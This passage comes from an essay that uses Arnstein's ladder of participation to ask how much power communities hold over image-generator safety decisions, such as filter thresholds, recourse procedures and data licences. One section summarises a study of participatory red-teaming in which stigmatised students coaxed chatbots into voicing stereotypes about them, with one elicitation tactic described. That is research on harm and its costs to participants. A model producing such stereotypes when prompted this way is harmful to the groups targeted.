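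The last argument is that no single community knows enough to judge every risk. People with dwarfism can recognise an insulting picture of themselves, but that does not qualify them to judge whether a diagram would help somebody make a toxin. This is a sound objection to letting a community approve a launch alone, but it also applies to the company's employees. OpenAI consulted a bioweapons expert because its own tests could not settle the question, and nobody took this to mean that the expert should run the whole launch. A community could likewise have a say on the harm it understands best.

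### Does participation suit general-purpose models?

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) give a different reason to doubt that communities can shape a release. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, they argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt to many tasks. Participation works best when people can discuss a specific use in a specific place, but developers intend these models for every purpose and place.

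They therefore recommend participation closer to the point of use, where communities could help decide how a particular application uses the model. They also propose a middle layer between the application and the general model, in which people who share a field, such as journalism or clinical care, develop common rules and technical tools. Their input would then reach many applications without having to be gathered again for each one.

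For image generators, this suggests that a disability organisation might achieve more by working with a publisher of children's books than by trying to influence ChatGPT. The organisation and publisher could discuss actual readers and illustrations, and the publisher could agree not to print any picture the organisation rejected. Employees similarly told Groves and colleagues that discussions of specific products produced clearer feedback.

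Depictions of people are an unusually concrete part of a general-purpose model. A blind person can tell that a cane is wrong without knowing whether the picture will appear in a textbook or an advertisement. The three organisations that worked with Microsoft defined good pictures without a particular application in mind. If the underlying model cannot draw an adult with dwarfism who looks like an adult, a publisher using it can reject the pictures, but only the developer can retrain the model or withhold it.

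## What would shared or delegated power over an image generator require?

A community shares power over an image generator only if the company must reach agreement with it before doing certain things. There seems to be no public example of a company accepting this for a commercial product, although researchers have built or simulated several parts of such an arrangement.

### What each upper rung would look like

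On the partnership rung, a company and one or more community organisations might set up a joint board on representational harm. Their agreement would list the decisions it covers, such as the definition of harm, the test prompts and the filter threshold, and neither side could change the list alone. Before each launch, the company would show the board test pictures and negotiate over any objections.

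It is difficult to decide what should happen if negotiation fails. If the company can launch anyway after two weeks, the board can delay a launch but is otherwise only consulted. Few companies will sign an agreement that lets the board hold up a launch indefinitely. One compromise is to send deadlocks to an arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance, with a deadline of perhaps ten working days. The company would risk a short delay and the community would risk losing the argument, but neither could impose its own answer.

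The community would also need money to hire its own engineers. Otherwise it would have to rely on the company's judgment of whether a stricter filter is feasible. The agreement should set this funding in advance and last longer than any single version of the model, so that it doesn't expire in the middle of a dispute, as Philadelphia's contract did.

Delegated power would give a community more control over fewer decisions. An organisation of people with dwarfism, for example, might hold most of the seats on a board that decides how the generator depicts them, or a veto over those decisions. The company would still decide everything else, much as New Haven's residents controlled one plan but not the city government.

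Citizen control would require the community to own and run a model or dataset, perhaps with outside grants. The community would choose the training pictures, hire the staff and decide who may use the result. But it would control only its own model, and most people would probably keep using commercial ones.

| Arrangement | Who holds what power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph collections with community licences | Disability organisations set the terms of use | Built |
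| An image model tuned on Montréal residents' choices | Residents set the criteria; researchers trained the model | Built and tested |
| A filter trained on a community's ratings | Researchers set the threshold | Scorer built; filtering simulated |
| Complaints that trigger repairs | The affected group and a citizen jury approve each repair | Simulated |
| Standing residents' panels | Residents can block a project early and recommend a pause later | Proposed |
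| A joint board, or a community veto over a filter | Company and community have to agree | Hypothetical |

### Complaints that trigger a repair

In *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025), Rashid Mushkani, an urban planning researcher in Montréal, works out in detail how complaints could force a change to a model. The paper considers cities that use image generators to show residents how a street might look. "Recourse" usually means a way for one person to change an automated decision, such as a refused loan. Mushkani extends it to groups, who file "visual bug reports" containing the prompt, the pictures, the type of harm and a proposed remedy.

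Each report receives a mandate score:

M = s × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) × r × q

Here s is the severity of the harm, r is how representative the people reporting it are, and q is the quality of the evidence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of people reporting is n, and τ controls how quickly extra people stop adding to the score. If M reaches a set threshold, the operators have to act.

Suppose severity is 0.8, representativeness is 0.6, evidence is 0.7, τ is 20 and the threshold is 0.12. Complaints from eight people would score 0.11, just below the threshold, and complaints from nine would just reach it. Complaints from a hundred would score 0.33. But if representativeness were 0.2, the score could never exceed 0.112, so it would stay below the threshold however many people complained.

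This stops a large but unrepresentative campaign from forcing a change, but it could also shut out a small community. Mushkani suggests measuring representativeness by how closely the people reporting match the population. If the population is the whole city, a complaint made only by people with dwarfism would score badly, even though they are the people best placed to make it. Comparing them with other people with dwarfism would avoid the problem.

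Once a report passes, the operators choose among four repairs. They start by changing the prompt if that works in tests. Otherwise, they change the training data or the reward model, which scores pictures and so steers what the generator produces.

| Repair | What it does | Median time | Problem came back within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-prompt | Adds protective wording to the prompt | 2.1 days | 38.1% |
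| Negative prompt | Lists things to leave out | 3.4 days | 21.3% |
| Dataset edit | Adds or corrects training pictures | 13.5 days | 17.5% |
| Reward-model change | Changes which pictures the system favours | 21.9 days | 18.2% |

The operators then regenerate a standard set of test pictures. They can close the case only if the problem rarely recurs, the affected group signs off and a citizen jury approves. The group and the jury can each stop the operators from declaring a problem solved, a form of shared power that none of the focus group studies offered. Neither the group nor the jury has a say over whether the model launches, and whoever sets the threshold decides how often the procedure starts.

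### What the 93%, 75% and 81% measure

All these figures come from a simulation in which Mushkani generated 240 artificial reports attributed to six groups, including seniors, newcomers and the African diaspora. No resident filed a report, and nobody repaired a model. The simulation gave each report a hidden label for whether it needed action, and Mushkani checked how well the mandate score recovered those labels.

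The published percentages imply that 156 of the 240 reports needed action. With a threshold of 0.12, the formula selected 126 reports, and 117 of them were among the 156. Its precision was 93% (117 of 126) and its recall was 75% (117 of 156). It missed the other 39. Acting on every report would have caught all 156, with a precision of 65%.

A threshold of 0.16 raised precision to 96% but lowered recall to 52%. A city with little money for repairs might accept that, but the people who made the 75 missed reports might object.

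Mushkani got the later figure of 81% recall by raising the representativeness value by 0.05, to stand for rotating juries that bring in a wider range of people. The formula then selected about ten more reports that needed action and about three more that did not, so precision fell to 91%. This is weak evidence for juries, because higher representativeness raises the scores and a slightly lower threshold would have had much the same effect. The simulation also does not show that a real jury would make the reports more representative.

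The 93% therefore measures how well a formula agreed with a simulation, and is weak evidence of how well the formula would recognise harm to real people. Mushkani plans to test the procedure with partners.

### The Right to AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make a wider case for such arrangements in *Position*, arguing that people should help govern the AI systems that affect them. This "Right to AI" goes beyond a right to an explanation or an appeal, since people would help set a system's goals, data practices and acceptable risks.

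One adaptation of Arnstein's ladder has four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. In the second, companies take some feedback into account, and in the third, governments set rules and hold consultations. In the top tier, citizens oversee how AI is used and audited, and communities own training data through cooperatives or through data trusts, whose trustees must manage the data in the communities' interests.

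Among the nine examples, the real case closest to the top tier is an initiative by Māori communities to control who may use their language data. Another example shows the risk of lacking such control, since outsiders turned some of African volunteers' machine translation work into commercial assets. Neither case involves images.

Mushkani and colleagues discuss the objection that local bodies may lack expertise or favour local prejudices. They answer that communities can set the values and goals while specialists handle technical details. This division works less well for an output filter, because choosing its threshold is both a technical decision and a value judgement.

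The paper is also vague about how citizens would gain this power. It recommends local AI councils that begin as advisory bodies and may gain authority over time. Arnstein's evidence gives little reason to expect councils to gain authority without pressure, because in nearly all the cities that shared power, residents had to force the city to do so.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes more specific institutions for cities that use AI in planning. A standing panel of residents, called a deliberative cell, would keep a public register of the standards people agree on and those they dispute. The panel could recommend pausing a system or returning to an earlier version, for example if complaints cluster in one neighbourhood or officials treat generated pictures as evidence of public support. Council committees would authorise important uses, and purchase contracts would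 set the conditions for a pause and give the city the right to an independent audit.

*The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), would let the panel block a project at the start if its plan reduces disputed values to a single score without justification or gives residents no way to complain. By the pilot stage, the panel could only recommend suspension. This change fits a drop from partnership to placation on Arnstein's ladder, so residents would lose power just as the system began to affect people.

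These proposals depend on the city's ability to refuse to buy. Ordinary ChatGPT users have no comparable bargaining power, but a disability organisation could ask a school system or a public broadcaster to buy only generators that meet the organisation's guideline. The company would then have a financial reason to negotiate.

The Montréal group has also built and tested a model. Over two years, the group worked with 30 community organisations to reduce 634 ideas about good public spaces to six criteria, such as safety and inclusivity. Eighteen people compared pairs of pictures, and the researchers used 35,510 of those comparisons to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source generator.

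At a later workshop, 25 residents made 2,100 comparisons. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 and the original in 300, and expressed no preference in the other 1,100, more than half of the total. Mushkani argues that a city should treat this lack of preference as a reason for more discussion as well as more training, because a picture may not contain enough information to show whether a place feels welcoming.

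Training also discarded some disagreement. The method needed one winner for each pair, so the researchers left out ties and took the majority across the three criteria each person judged. The residents had a large role in defining a good picture, but the researchers decided how to turn their answers into a model.

### Can a community license or withdraw its pictures?

A community that owns a dataset can set terms for its use, and the disability organisations that worked with Microsoft have begun to do this for their Community Libraries. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) interviewed the three project leads, ran a webinar on copyright and then helped each lead draft a licence.

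The leads were offered two standard licences. CC0 lets anyone use the pictures for anything, without giving credit. CC BY-SA requires users to credit the organisation and to share any adapted version on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA, which they associated with more ownership and control. They could then add their own clauses, and suggestions included bans on pornography, defamation and surveillance.

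Both starting licences allow commercial use, and the organisations' contracts had already asked for open release. The leads could rewrite the clauses, but the exercise began from the assumption that they would share the pictures. The American lead explored whether companies should need permission to access them. Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, lets owners screen access requests. Such screening would give an organisation something close to a veto over new users of its photographs.

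Withdrawing photographs is harder because the standard CC BY-SA licence is irrevocable. An organisation can stop distributing its photographs, but it cannot cancel the rights of people who already have them and follow the terms. An organisation that wanted a right of withdrawal would need a different contract. The contract might, for instance, give each company access for two years, then require the company to delete the photographs and leave them out of future training.

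Any such terms are hard to enforce, a worry Choksi and colleagues also report. Outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model which photographs its developers used, so an organisation without a right to inspect the training data might never discover a breach. A data trust could do this work for several organisations, but European data protection law does not currently let people transfer to a trustee some of their rights, such as the right to have data erased.

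### A veto over one filter

Suppose an American organisation of people with dwarfism gains a veto over the filter threshold for pictures of its members. The filter uses the organisation's Community Scorer and blocks any picture with a predicted rating below 4. The scorer gives whole numbers, so the realistic alternative thresholds are 3 and 5.

Now the company wants to lower the threshold to 3 because users complain about blocked pictures. If the organisation would call 500 of 1,000 pictures good and 500 bad, a threshold of 4 would let through 400 good pictures and 175 bad ones, and block the other 100 good ones. These figures are based on roughly the middle of the results for the simulated filter in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*. A threshold of 3 would probably let through some of those 100 good pictures, but also more bad ones. The organisation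 thinks this is a poor trade and refuses, so the threshold stays at 4.

The veto works here because the threshold was already where the organisation wanted it. If the company had launched with a threshold of 3, the organisation could have blocked a reduction but not forced an increase. The organisation would also need a right to propose changes, or a rule that the filter cannot run until both sides agree on the first setting.

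The company could also get around the veto by leaving the threshold at 4 and retraining the scorer to give higher ratings, or by applying the filter to fewer prompts. The veto therefore has to cover the scorer and the rules for when the filter runs. The company might also refuse every request for a picture of someone with dwarfism, so the agreement should set both a minimum share of good pictures that get through and a maximum share of bad ones.

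Next, the organisation disagrees with its Kenyan counterpart, which has its own scorer. A user asks for "a teacher with dwarfism" without mentioning a country. If the picture has to pass both filters, and each independently lets through 80% of good pictures, 64% of good pictures will reach the user. The real figure would probably be higher because the two organisations would agree about many pictures, but each additional filter would block more of them.

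It would be better to apply the Kenyan filter to prompts about Kenya and the American one to prompts about the United States than to average the two standards, which could produce a filter that neither organisation accepts. Xu and colleagues likewise warn against merging different communities' guidelines into one. For prompts that don't specify a place, the user could choose, or the two organisations could negotiate a default. Neither organisation should have a veto over how the other's members appear.

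The organisation may also be divided. The American organisation that Choksi and colleagues studied makes major decisions by majority vote of its board, but its priorities shift after elections and long-standing families have extra influence. Its conference committee once moved members' registration data to a system that the board could not access. A company would need to know whose refusal counts, so the agreement should name the body that holds the veto, such as the elected board, and set out how members can challenge its decisions.

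Some users, including some of the organisation's own members, will disagree with it. A man with dwarfism might want a picture of himself as an elf for a fantasy game, which the dwarfism guideline would treat as harmful. Joanne Jang of OpenAI argued that company employees should not decide what people may create, and the same argument can apply to an advocacy organisation.

Letting only people with dwarfism override the filter would force them to prove their disability to a company. It would be less intrusive to let any user appeal against a block and explain what the picture is for. The organisation could review a sample of these appeals every month and agree exceptions with the company. It would then have authority over the general rule without approving each picture.

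### Models that nobody can recall

This veto works only while the company runs the filter on its own computers. Some developers instead publish their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Users can then remove the filter, and the threshold that the organisation negotiated has no effect on their copies.

Xu and colleagues tested how three image generators depict disabled people. One of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, is open source. If an organisation objected to that model now, the developer could correct the next version and stop offering the old one, and websites could remove their copies, but copies on people's own computers would keep working.

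For a downloadable model, a community therefore needs its veto before the developer releases the weights, and the veto should cover the model itself more than the filter. The organisation could, for example, ask the developer to train on its photographs and to show that the model draws adults with dwarfism as adults. Users could still retrain the model to produce insulting pictures, but people who used it as downloaded would have a better model. Allowing a delay is also easier to justify here than for a hosted service, because the developer cannot correct a mistake in copies that people already have.

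But downloadable models also make citizen control more practical. The Montréal researchers could adjust Stable Diffusion XL because it was open source. A disability organisation that could pay for engineers and computers could adjust the model with its own photographs, set its own filter and offer the result to schools and publishers. No company could then take the model away or change how it draws the organisation's members.

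## Is the ladder a fair measure of participation?

Arnstein's ladder is a fair measure of who has power over a decision, but a poor one of other things people want from participation, such as being understood, learning something or avoiding harm. Critics have made this point for decades, mostly about hospitals, rivers and town planning, and several of their objections also apply to focus groups about image generators.

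The ladder is still widely used. Varwell (2022), in *A Literature Review of Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, found more than 23,000 citations of the 1969 article and reviewed 69 works that discuss or adapt it. One adaptation turns the ladder into a wheel, so that no kind of participation ranks above another. Another adds rungs below manipulation for conflicts that involve coercion or violence. Varwell concludes that the original remains useful because it focuses on power. Varwell is a sympathetic reviewer, who works in student engagement and names Arnstein as an inspiration.

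### Knowledge and process

In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, Tritter and McCallum (2006) draw on evidence about patients' involvement in health services in the UK and four other countries. They argue that Arnstein's emphasis on power leaves out the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals have, and the value of the process itself, since taking part is the goal for some patients.

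*Dare we jump off Arnstein's ladder?* (Collins and Ison, 2006) quotes Tritter and McCallum's point that some people do not want to be involved at all. They would replace the ladder with a mosaic. Patients, communities, voluntary organisations and health professionals are tiles of different shapes and colours, and the picture makes sense only when they fit together.

This criticism applies to the image studies. The survey by Ungless and colleagues and the British workshops are both on the consultation rung, although the workshops changed the researchers' understanding of their subject much more.

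But Arnstein set out to measure power rather than knowledge, and a company can easily waste what participants know when they lack power. Bangladeshi participants can explain that the writing in a picture is Hindi, and the company can still release its next model with the same mistake. A mosaic would not reveal this because no tile ranks below another. A company could present any focus group as a valuable tile without saying who makes the decisions.

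The ladder's critics also complain that it makes anything short of citizen control look like a failure, even if the participants are content. Mack's participants, for example, might have been happy if a company had just made the modest changes they asked for.

Contentment is an unreliable guide, though, because it depends on what people think they can get, as Arnstein's example of the playground surveys showed. People can also use a scale of power without treating the top as the goal. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) built a similar scale for AI projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, and they caution that community ownership may not be the right aim for every project.

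### Disputes about what the problem is

Collins and Ison base their criticism on research into managing rivers and the land around them. One group's use of land or water affects everyone else, and nobody can say with confidence what the problem is or how to solve it. Collins and Ison argue that the ladder is little help here because it describes how people share power, not how they might come to agree on what the problem is.

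They propose "social learning" instead, in which the people involved work out the problem together and their roles may change along the way. This can include what organisational theorists call double-loop learning, in which people question their aims as well as their methods. For example, a team improving its test for cultural accuracy might also ask whether any universal test could judge a culture.

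The British workshops moved from the first kind of learning to the second when participants objected to the researchers' planned benchmark. The Kenyan organisation for blind people also revised its idea of a good picture after its project lead met blind farmers. In both cases, the ladder can show who made the final decisions, but it leaves out much of what made the work valuable.

Social learning suits river management better than it suits the governance of image generators. People who share a river usually have to act together to improve it, which gives them a reason to keep talking. A company can release a model without any community's agreement, so it could take part sincerely in months of joint learning and then ignore the conclusions. Learning together can help define a harm, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it, and the ladder is useful for judging who that is.

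Collins and Ison also cite Bishop and Davis's argument that a single line from non-participation to citizen control treats all policy problems alike, when different problems need different kinds of participation. Placing each safety decision on the ladder separately partly answers this objection, because a community might reasonably want control over the definition of a good picture but only consultation about how the company stores its test results.

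### Who may speak for a community?

The ladder does not measure who is missing from a study. Only one participant in the South Asian focus groups, a Dalit academic, described the stereotypes in pictures of Dalit life. If she had not taken part, the study would probably have missed them, but it would still have been on the consultation rung.

Moving some members of a community to a higher rung could leave others worse off. If a company gave a panel of upper-caste Indians a veto over pictures of India, the panel would have far more power than any of the focus groups, but it might see nothing wrong with a model that draws all Indian women as upper-caste. Dalits might be better off with a consultation that included them, even though consultation is a lower rung.

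Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and found that project leads had chosen the participants in 74 of them. Only 6 papers described leads using relationships with community groups to help find people. One industry employee told the researchers about asking company colleagues to represent a demographic group.

An employee interviewed by Groves and colleagues imitated the reasoning behind an earlier project: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Two other interviewees said that companies often bring together subject experts instead of ordinary members of the public.

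Working with an advocacy organisation is an improvement because its members can question what their representative says. But many people with dwarfism or sight loss do not belong to one, and the members who attend a meeting may be atypical, like the city dwellers at the Nairobi workshop for blind people.

Microsoft's Community Scorers add further steps between a community and the judgement made on its behalf. The organisation represents the community, one project lead represents the organisation, and the software replaces the lead. Delgado and colleagues call such substitutes proxies. They warn that a human proxy may not share the views of the people represented, and that a software proxy preserves views that people may later change.

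People can change their minds even during a single exercise. One interviewee had asked people to compare ways of allocating a resource, and many had different priorities by the end. For example, someone might start by thinking about their own access and then consider poverty and other people's needs. The Kenyan lead similarly rated some pictures differently six months later.

Arnstein wanted community representatives to answer to an organised group of residents. Microsoft's project leads had members to answer to, but it is unclear how those members could overrule a rating.

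Organisers can choose participants more fairly in two common ways, but each has a weakness. Random selection can leave out small groups. If a minority makes up 2% of a population, a random panel of 50 will include one person from it on average, but the chance that it includes none is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Deliberately recruiting from marginalised groups guarantees them seats, but the organiser then decides which groups count. A panel could combine the two methods by filling most seats at random and reserving the rest for marginalised groups.

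Anyone using the ladder also needs to ask which members of a community hold the power. Divisions within the community do not justify leaving the decision to a company, whose employees usually represent the community even less well.

### What taking part costs people

Participation can hurt the people who take part. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* with 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. South Koreans often regard them as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul, and some employers discriminate against them.

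The researchers asked participants to make a chatbot express these stereotypes. They first excluded seven volunteers who showed signs that the task might revive a trauma. Each participant filled in psychological questionnaires, spent 45 minutes on the task with a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and filled in most of the questionnaires again. A breathing exercise and an interview followed. The session took at least two hours, and each participant received $38.

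Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many drew on their own lives. One private tutor asked a chatbot to imagine what a parent would say about a tutor from a regional university after the tutor left the room.

| Measure | Change after the task | Size of change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
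| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

Cohen's d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 or more a large effect. The fall in esteem for the group only just reached statistical significance.

Five of the 20 people reacted so badly that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Several wondered whether the chatbot was repeating what other people secretly thought of them. One participant, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of trying to make ChatGPT agree that people from regional universities are inferior.

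Fourteen participants said the session was too short, and most were willing to take part again. They were proud of their skill and thought their experience helped them notice things outsiders would miss. Kim and colleagues describe them as moving from passive users to "proactive guardians" of AI.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the distress came from seeing insults about one's own group and how much from seeing insults at all. It also had no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. The study used chatbots, and degrading pictures might upset people more or less than text.

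The participants felt empowered, but they could not make OpenAI or Google change anything about the chatbots. Arnstein's ladder is useful here because it separates feeling empowered from having authority, and a company could easily offer people the feeling instead of the authority.

These participants bore the burdens of the work without any authority, so the experiment does not show that higher rungs are worse for people. Members of a joint board would also have to look at degrading pictures, perhaps every month, but they could set their own limits on how many. Kim and colleagues suggest making such work easier by also counting a chatbot's good answers as achievements, so that participants can succeed without being insulted.

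Higher rungs do take more time. Without pay, few people could put in as many hours as Microsoft's project leads did. An industry employee told Delgado and colleagues that full participation was impossible because participants would have to come to the office and make every decision, leaving them without "a life to live". Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man that helps justify weaker forms of participation. A community can hold a veto over one decision without attending every meeting.

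### Who benefits, and who would rather refuse?

Even a successful project may do little for the people who helped. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) illustrate this in *Provocation* with an invented case. Thuy, an activist who works to preserve Vietnamese culture, labels photographs for a technology company. The company pays her once and uses the labels to improve its image generator.

Thuy and her neighbours may then have to pay to use the better model, even though they made the improvement possible. A textbook publisher may stop hiring Vietnamese advisers because it can now generate convincing pictures. Other people may use the more accurate images for impersonation or misinformation. Showing more Vietnamese faces in advertisements will not necessarily give Vietnamese people any political power.

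The case is speculative, so it shows how people could lose out but not how often they do. It also shows a gap in how people use the ladder. A community might have delegated power over what counts as a good picture and still lose in all these ways, because the losses come from other decisions, about prices, licences and permitted uses. The ladder can cover those decisions too, but only if somebody thinks to include them. Dalal and colleagues suggest, for instance, that licences could give communities continuing royalties.

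People may sometimes decide they do not want a better model. Dalal and colleagues cite queer researchers who noticed that voice-cloning software copied gay speakers poorly. The researchers decided against improving it because others might use it to mock or monitor gay people. Some participants in the South Asian focus groups similarly wondered about opting out of generated pictures.

Arnstein's ladder has no rung for refusal. A refusal that binds the company works as a veto and belongs near the top, but if someone only stays away from the focus group, the company can carry on without them. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants rule out using AI.

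Leaving a participation process can still be effective. Varwell describes research by Laskey and Nicholls on residents who felt caged by official participation and left it. After leaving, they could develop their own policies and disrupt the planning process. An advocacy organisation might likewise achieve more by publicly criticising an image generator than by sitting on its advisory committee, where it might have to keep quiet about what it saw.

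### A city's ladder and a global company

The officials Arnstein described worked for city governments whose councils answered to local voters, whereas a company answers to its owners and the law. An image generator may also depict people in countries where the company has no office. Residents of a New Haven neighbourhood could roughly agree on who belonged to it, but no similar boundary defines the people an image generator affects, many of whom have never used one.

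This makes it harder to say who the "citizens" are. A community can claim a say because it is depicted, and users can claim one because they want the pictures. For pictures of people with dwarfism, the group with the strongest claim is fairly clear. But when a decision affects everybody, such as whether to launch a model at all, no organisation can speak for them all.

But the lack of voters is a reason to pay more attention to power. Arnstein wrote about people whom elections had served badly, and people outside a company's home country cannot even vote for the politicians who regulate it. The ladder can describe their position accurately, but it doesn't show them how to improve it.

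Public criticism may also have less effect on companies than on mayors. An employee told Groves and colleagues that five years of bad headlines about the technology industry had not affected share prices or revenue. Most of their interviewees wanted regulation to encourage participation. Two cited the US Food and Drug Administration, which they said requires medical device developers to involve patients. A similar law for image generators could give communities some of the leverage that federal funding rules gave residents in the 1960s.

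Another objection is that the top rung can be a sign of neglect. Collins and Ison discuss Choguill's work on poor communities in developing countries. When the state gives people no support, they have to manage everything themselves, so Choguill puts self-management at the bottom of a revised ladder.

The ladder measures how much control a community has but not how well the result serves it, which is a weakness when the ladder is applied to AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit organisation that Dalal and colleagues discuss, built its own software to transcribe the Māori language and controls who may use its data. That is close to citizen control, but such groups often lack training data, money and computing power. If every company's image generator depicts a community's members badly, the community may have to build its own. It would then have more control than a community that a company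 serves well, but its images may still be worse.

### Three newer scales

Several researchers have tried to improve on Arnstein's categories. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, designed the five levels in *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) for decisions about data. Delgado and colleagues apply four modes of participation separately to four questions: why people take part, what they can change, who they are and how they contribute. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) proposes a ladder with three rungs, where each depends on the one below.

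The South Asian focus groups come out differently on each scale.

| Scale | Levels | Place of the South Asian focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| Arnstein | Eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control | Consultation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower | Consult, but with no report to participants on any effect on a product |
| Delgado and colleagues | Consult, include, collaborate, own | Mostly consult, but nearer to collaborate in suggesting prompts |
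| Ajmani and colleagues | Informedness, consent, agency | Participants probably reached consent and had a little agency over the prompts |

The Ada Lovelace Institute's definition of consultation is stricter than Arnstein's in one way, because it includes a promise to tell people how their views affected the result. Qadri's participants saw what the researchers had done with their prompts, but there is no sign that anyone told them what Google did with the findings.

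In other ways, the institute's scale is gentler than Arnstein's. It defines "involving" people in almost the same words Arnstein used for placation, in which citizens may advise but powerholders keep the right to decide. Arnstein meant "placation" as a criticism, whereas "involving" sounds like an accomplishment. The institute's scale also has no equivalent of manipulation or therapy.

This matters when a company rigs the exercise. Groves and colleagues heard about one case of manipulation, in which a team had orders to get a different answer. The project could pass as consultation on the institute's scale, because people gave their opinions. Delgado and colleagues have no separate level for it either, although they warn that some participation is worse than none. But it would fail on the lowest rung of Ajmani and colleagues' ladder if the participants did not know the company had already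 chosen the answer.

The main advantage of Delgado and colleagues' scale is that it can give one project several ratings. All 80 projects they examined let people influence the user interface, but only 8 let them contribute to decisions about the model itself, such as which features it used or where to set a threshold. Similarly, people in a focus group on text-to-image safety can comment on pictures without having a say in how the output filter is set.

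A project's method alone does not determine its place on these scales or on Arnstein's ladder. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 studies that used imagined futures to explore new technology, and they point out that this method can fit any of the four modes, depending on how researchers use it. Focus groups are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists them as a way to understand how people feel, but a community that owned a model could also use one to decide how to change it.

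The scale by Ajmani and colleagues is the most useful for people who never took part. They interviewed 12 people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with them, such as activists and people whose writing becomes training data. A volunteer who moderated an online community knew that companies were using its content to train language models. She could accept this or leave the community, so she was informed but had not consented.

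Arnstein's ladder starts with people whom officials have at least invited to a meeting. It does not cover the many people in a weaker position, who do not know that a developer used their photographs to train an image generator.

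## How can an outsider tell whether a focus group shaped a decision?

For each decision, an outsider has to find out what right the participants had and what changed because of them. Knowing one isn't enough, because a group can change a plan without having any rights, or have seats on a board and change nothing.

### Influence without authority in Denver

Planners in Denver's Model Cities programme assumed that residents "badly needed consumer education" because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash welfare or salary cheques. According to Arnstein, planners and residents then agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions.

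Arnstein classes this as consultation and mentions no right that would have let the residents insist. There is still good evidence that the residents influenced the plan, because the planners already had a different one and the residents told them something new. But the account comes from the programme's technical director, not from a resident, and Arnstein does not report whether the credit institutions ever opened.

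Arnstein quotes the training firm OSTI, which found that agency staff made most of the major planning decisions in Model Cities and that many policy boards approved them as a formality. A resident on such a board could vote on a plan without affecting it.

| | Model Cities | Image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and influence | New Haven residents wrote the plan and held most seats on the board that reviewed it | Three disability organisations chose the photographs in their own libraries |
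| Influence without authority | Denver residents changed the planners' minds | Participants in the British workshops talked researchers out of a benchmark |
| Authority without influence | Residents sat on boards that approved staff plans as a formality | Hypothetical: a community delegate has one of nine votes on each launch and always loses |
| Neither | Providence residents endorsed the city's plan for playgrounds | South Asian participants had no say in the launch of Google's Imagen and no documented effect on it |

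An outsider can easily miss a group's influence when the group has a strong right. If an organisation can veto a looser filter, the company may never propose one, so the organisation will never use its veto. An outsider who counts vetoes would wrongly conclude that the right made no difference.

### Take the decisions one at a time

For each of the seven safety decisions, from the definition of harm to changes after release, an outsider should ask what the participants could have done if the company had disagreed with them. The outsider can then use the tests that Arnstein's cases suggest to match the answer to a rung on the ladder.

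The best sources are contracts, terms of reference and minutes. If none of these gives participants any rights, it is safest to assume they had none, however friendly the sessions were. It also helps to decide where the focus group sits on Arnstein's ladder before looking at the results, since a good outcome can make a consultation look like a partnership.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites an argument that rating pictures on several scales does not count as participation if researchers defined the scales. Such ratings can greatly influence a filter, but the raters have not decided what it measures.

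The next step is to look for evidence that something changed.

| Evidence | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated recommendations | Whether participants asked before the company acted | The organiser may have left awkward requests off the list |
| The guideline before and after | Which lines are new, reworded or gone | New wording may have no effect on the filter |
| Reasons for refusals | Whether the company answered every request | "Not feasible" may be true or merely convenient |
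| Filter tests | Whether the old and new filters treat the same pictures differently | The company may have changed the filter for another reason |
| Release notes | Whether the launch date, audience or settings changed | Companies seldom explain why |

An outsider needs both the draft and the final text of a guideline to see what changed. Xu and colleagues say that two advocacy organisations validated and refined the guidelines on blindness and dwarfism. Without the draft, that could mean anything from correcting a few words to removing a harm that the organisations thought was wrong.

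Records of refused recommendations are useful because an organiser who lists only the accepted ones can make any exercise look successful. Government consultations have the same problem. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines how three countries consulted the public about AI, and one of its tests is whether the government showed evidence that it had used the feedback. The paper claims in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening".

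The tester should run the old and new versions of a filter on the same pictures. Xu and colleagues' data would suit this well because disability experts marked which of six harms each picture showed. A tester could check whether the filter improved on the particular harm a group had complained about. Changes to the guideline and to the filter need separate scores because AI models often apply such guidelines poorly, so a company could adopt a whole guideline and leave its users no better protected.

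Outsiders can do some of this without the company's help. After each new version, they could repeat the tests that Tian and colleagues ran on pictures of disabled people. But if the pictures improve, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the company changed the model or one of its filters.

### Why a match does not prove influence

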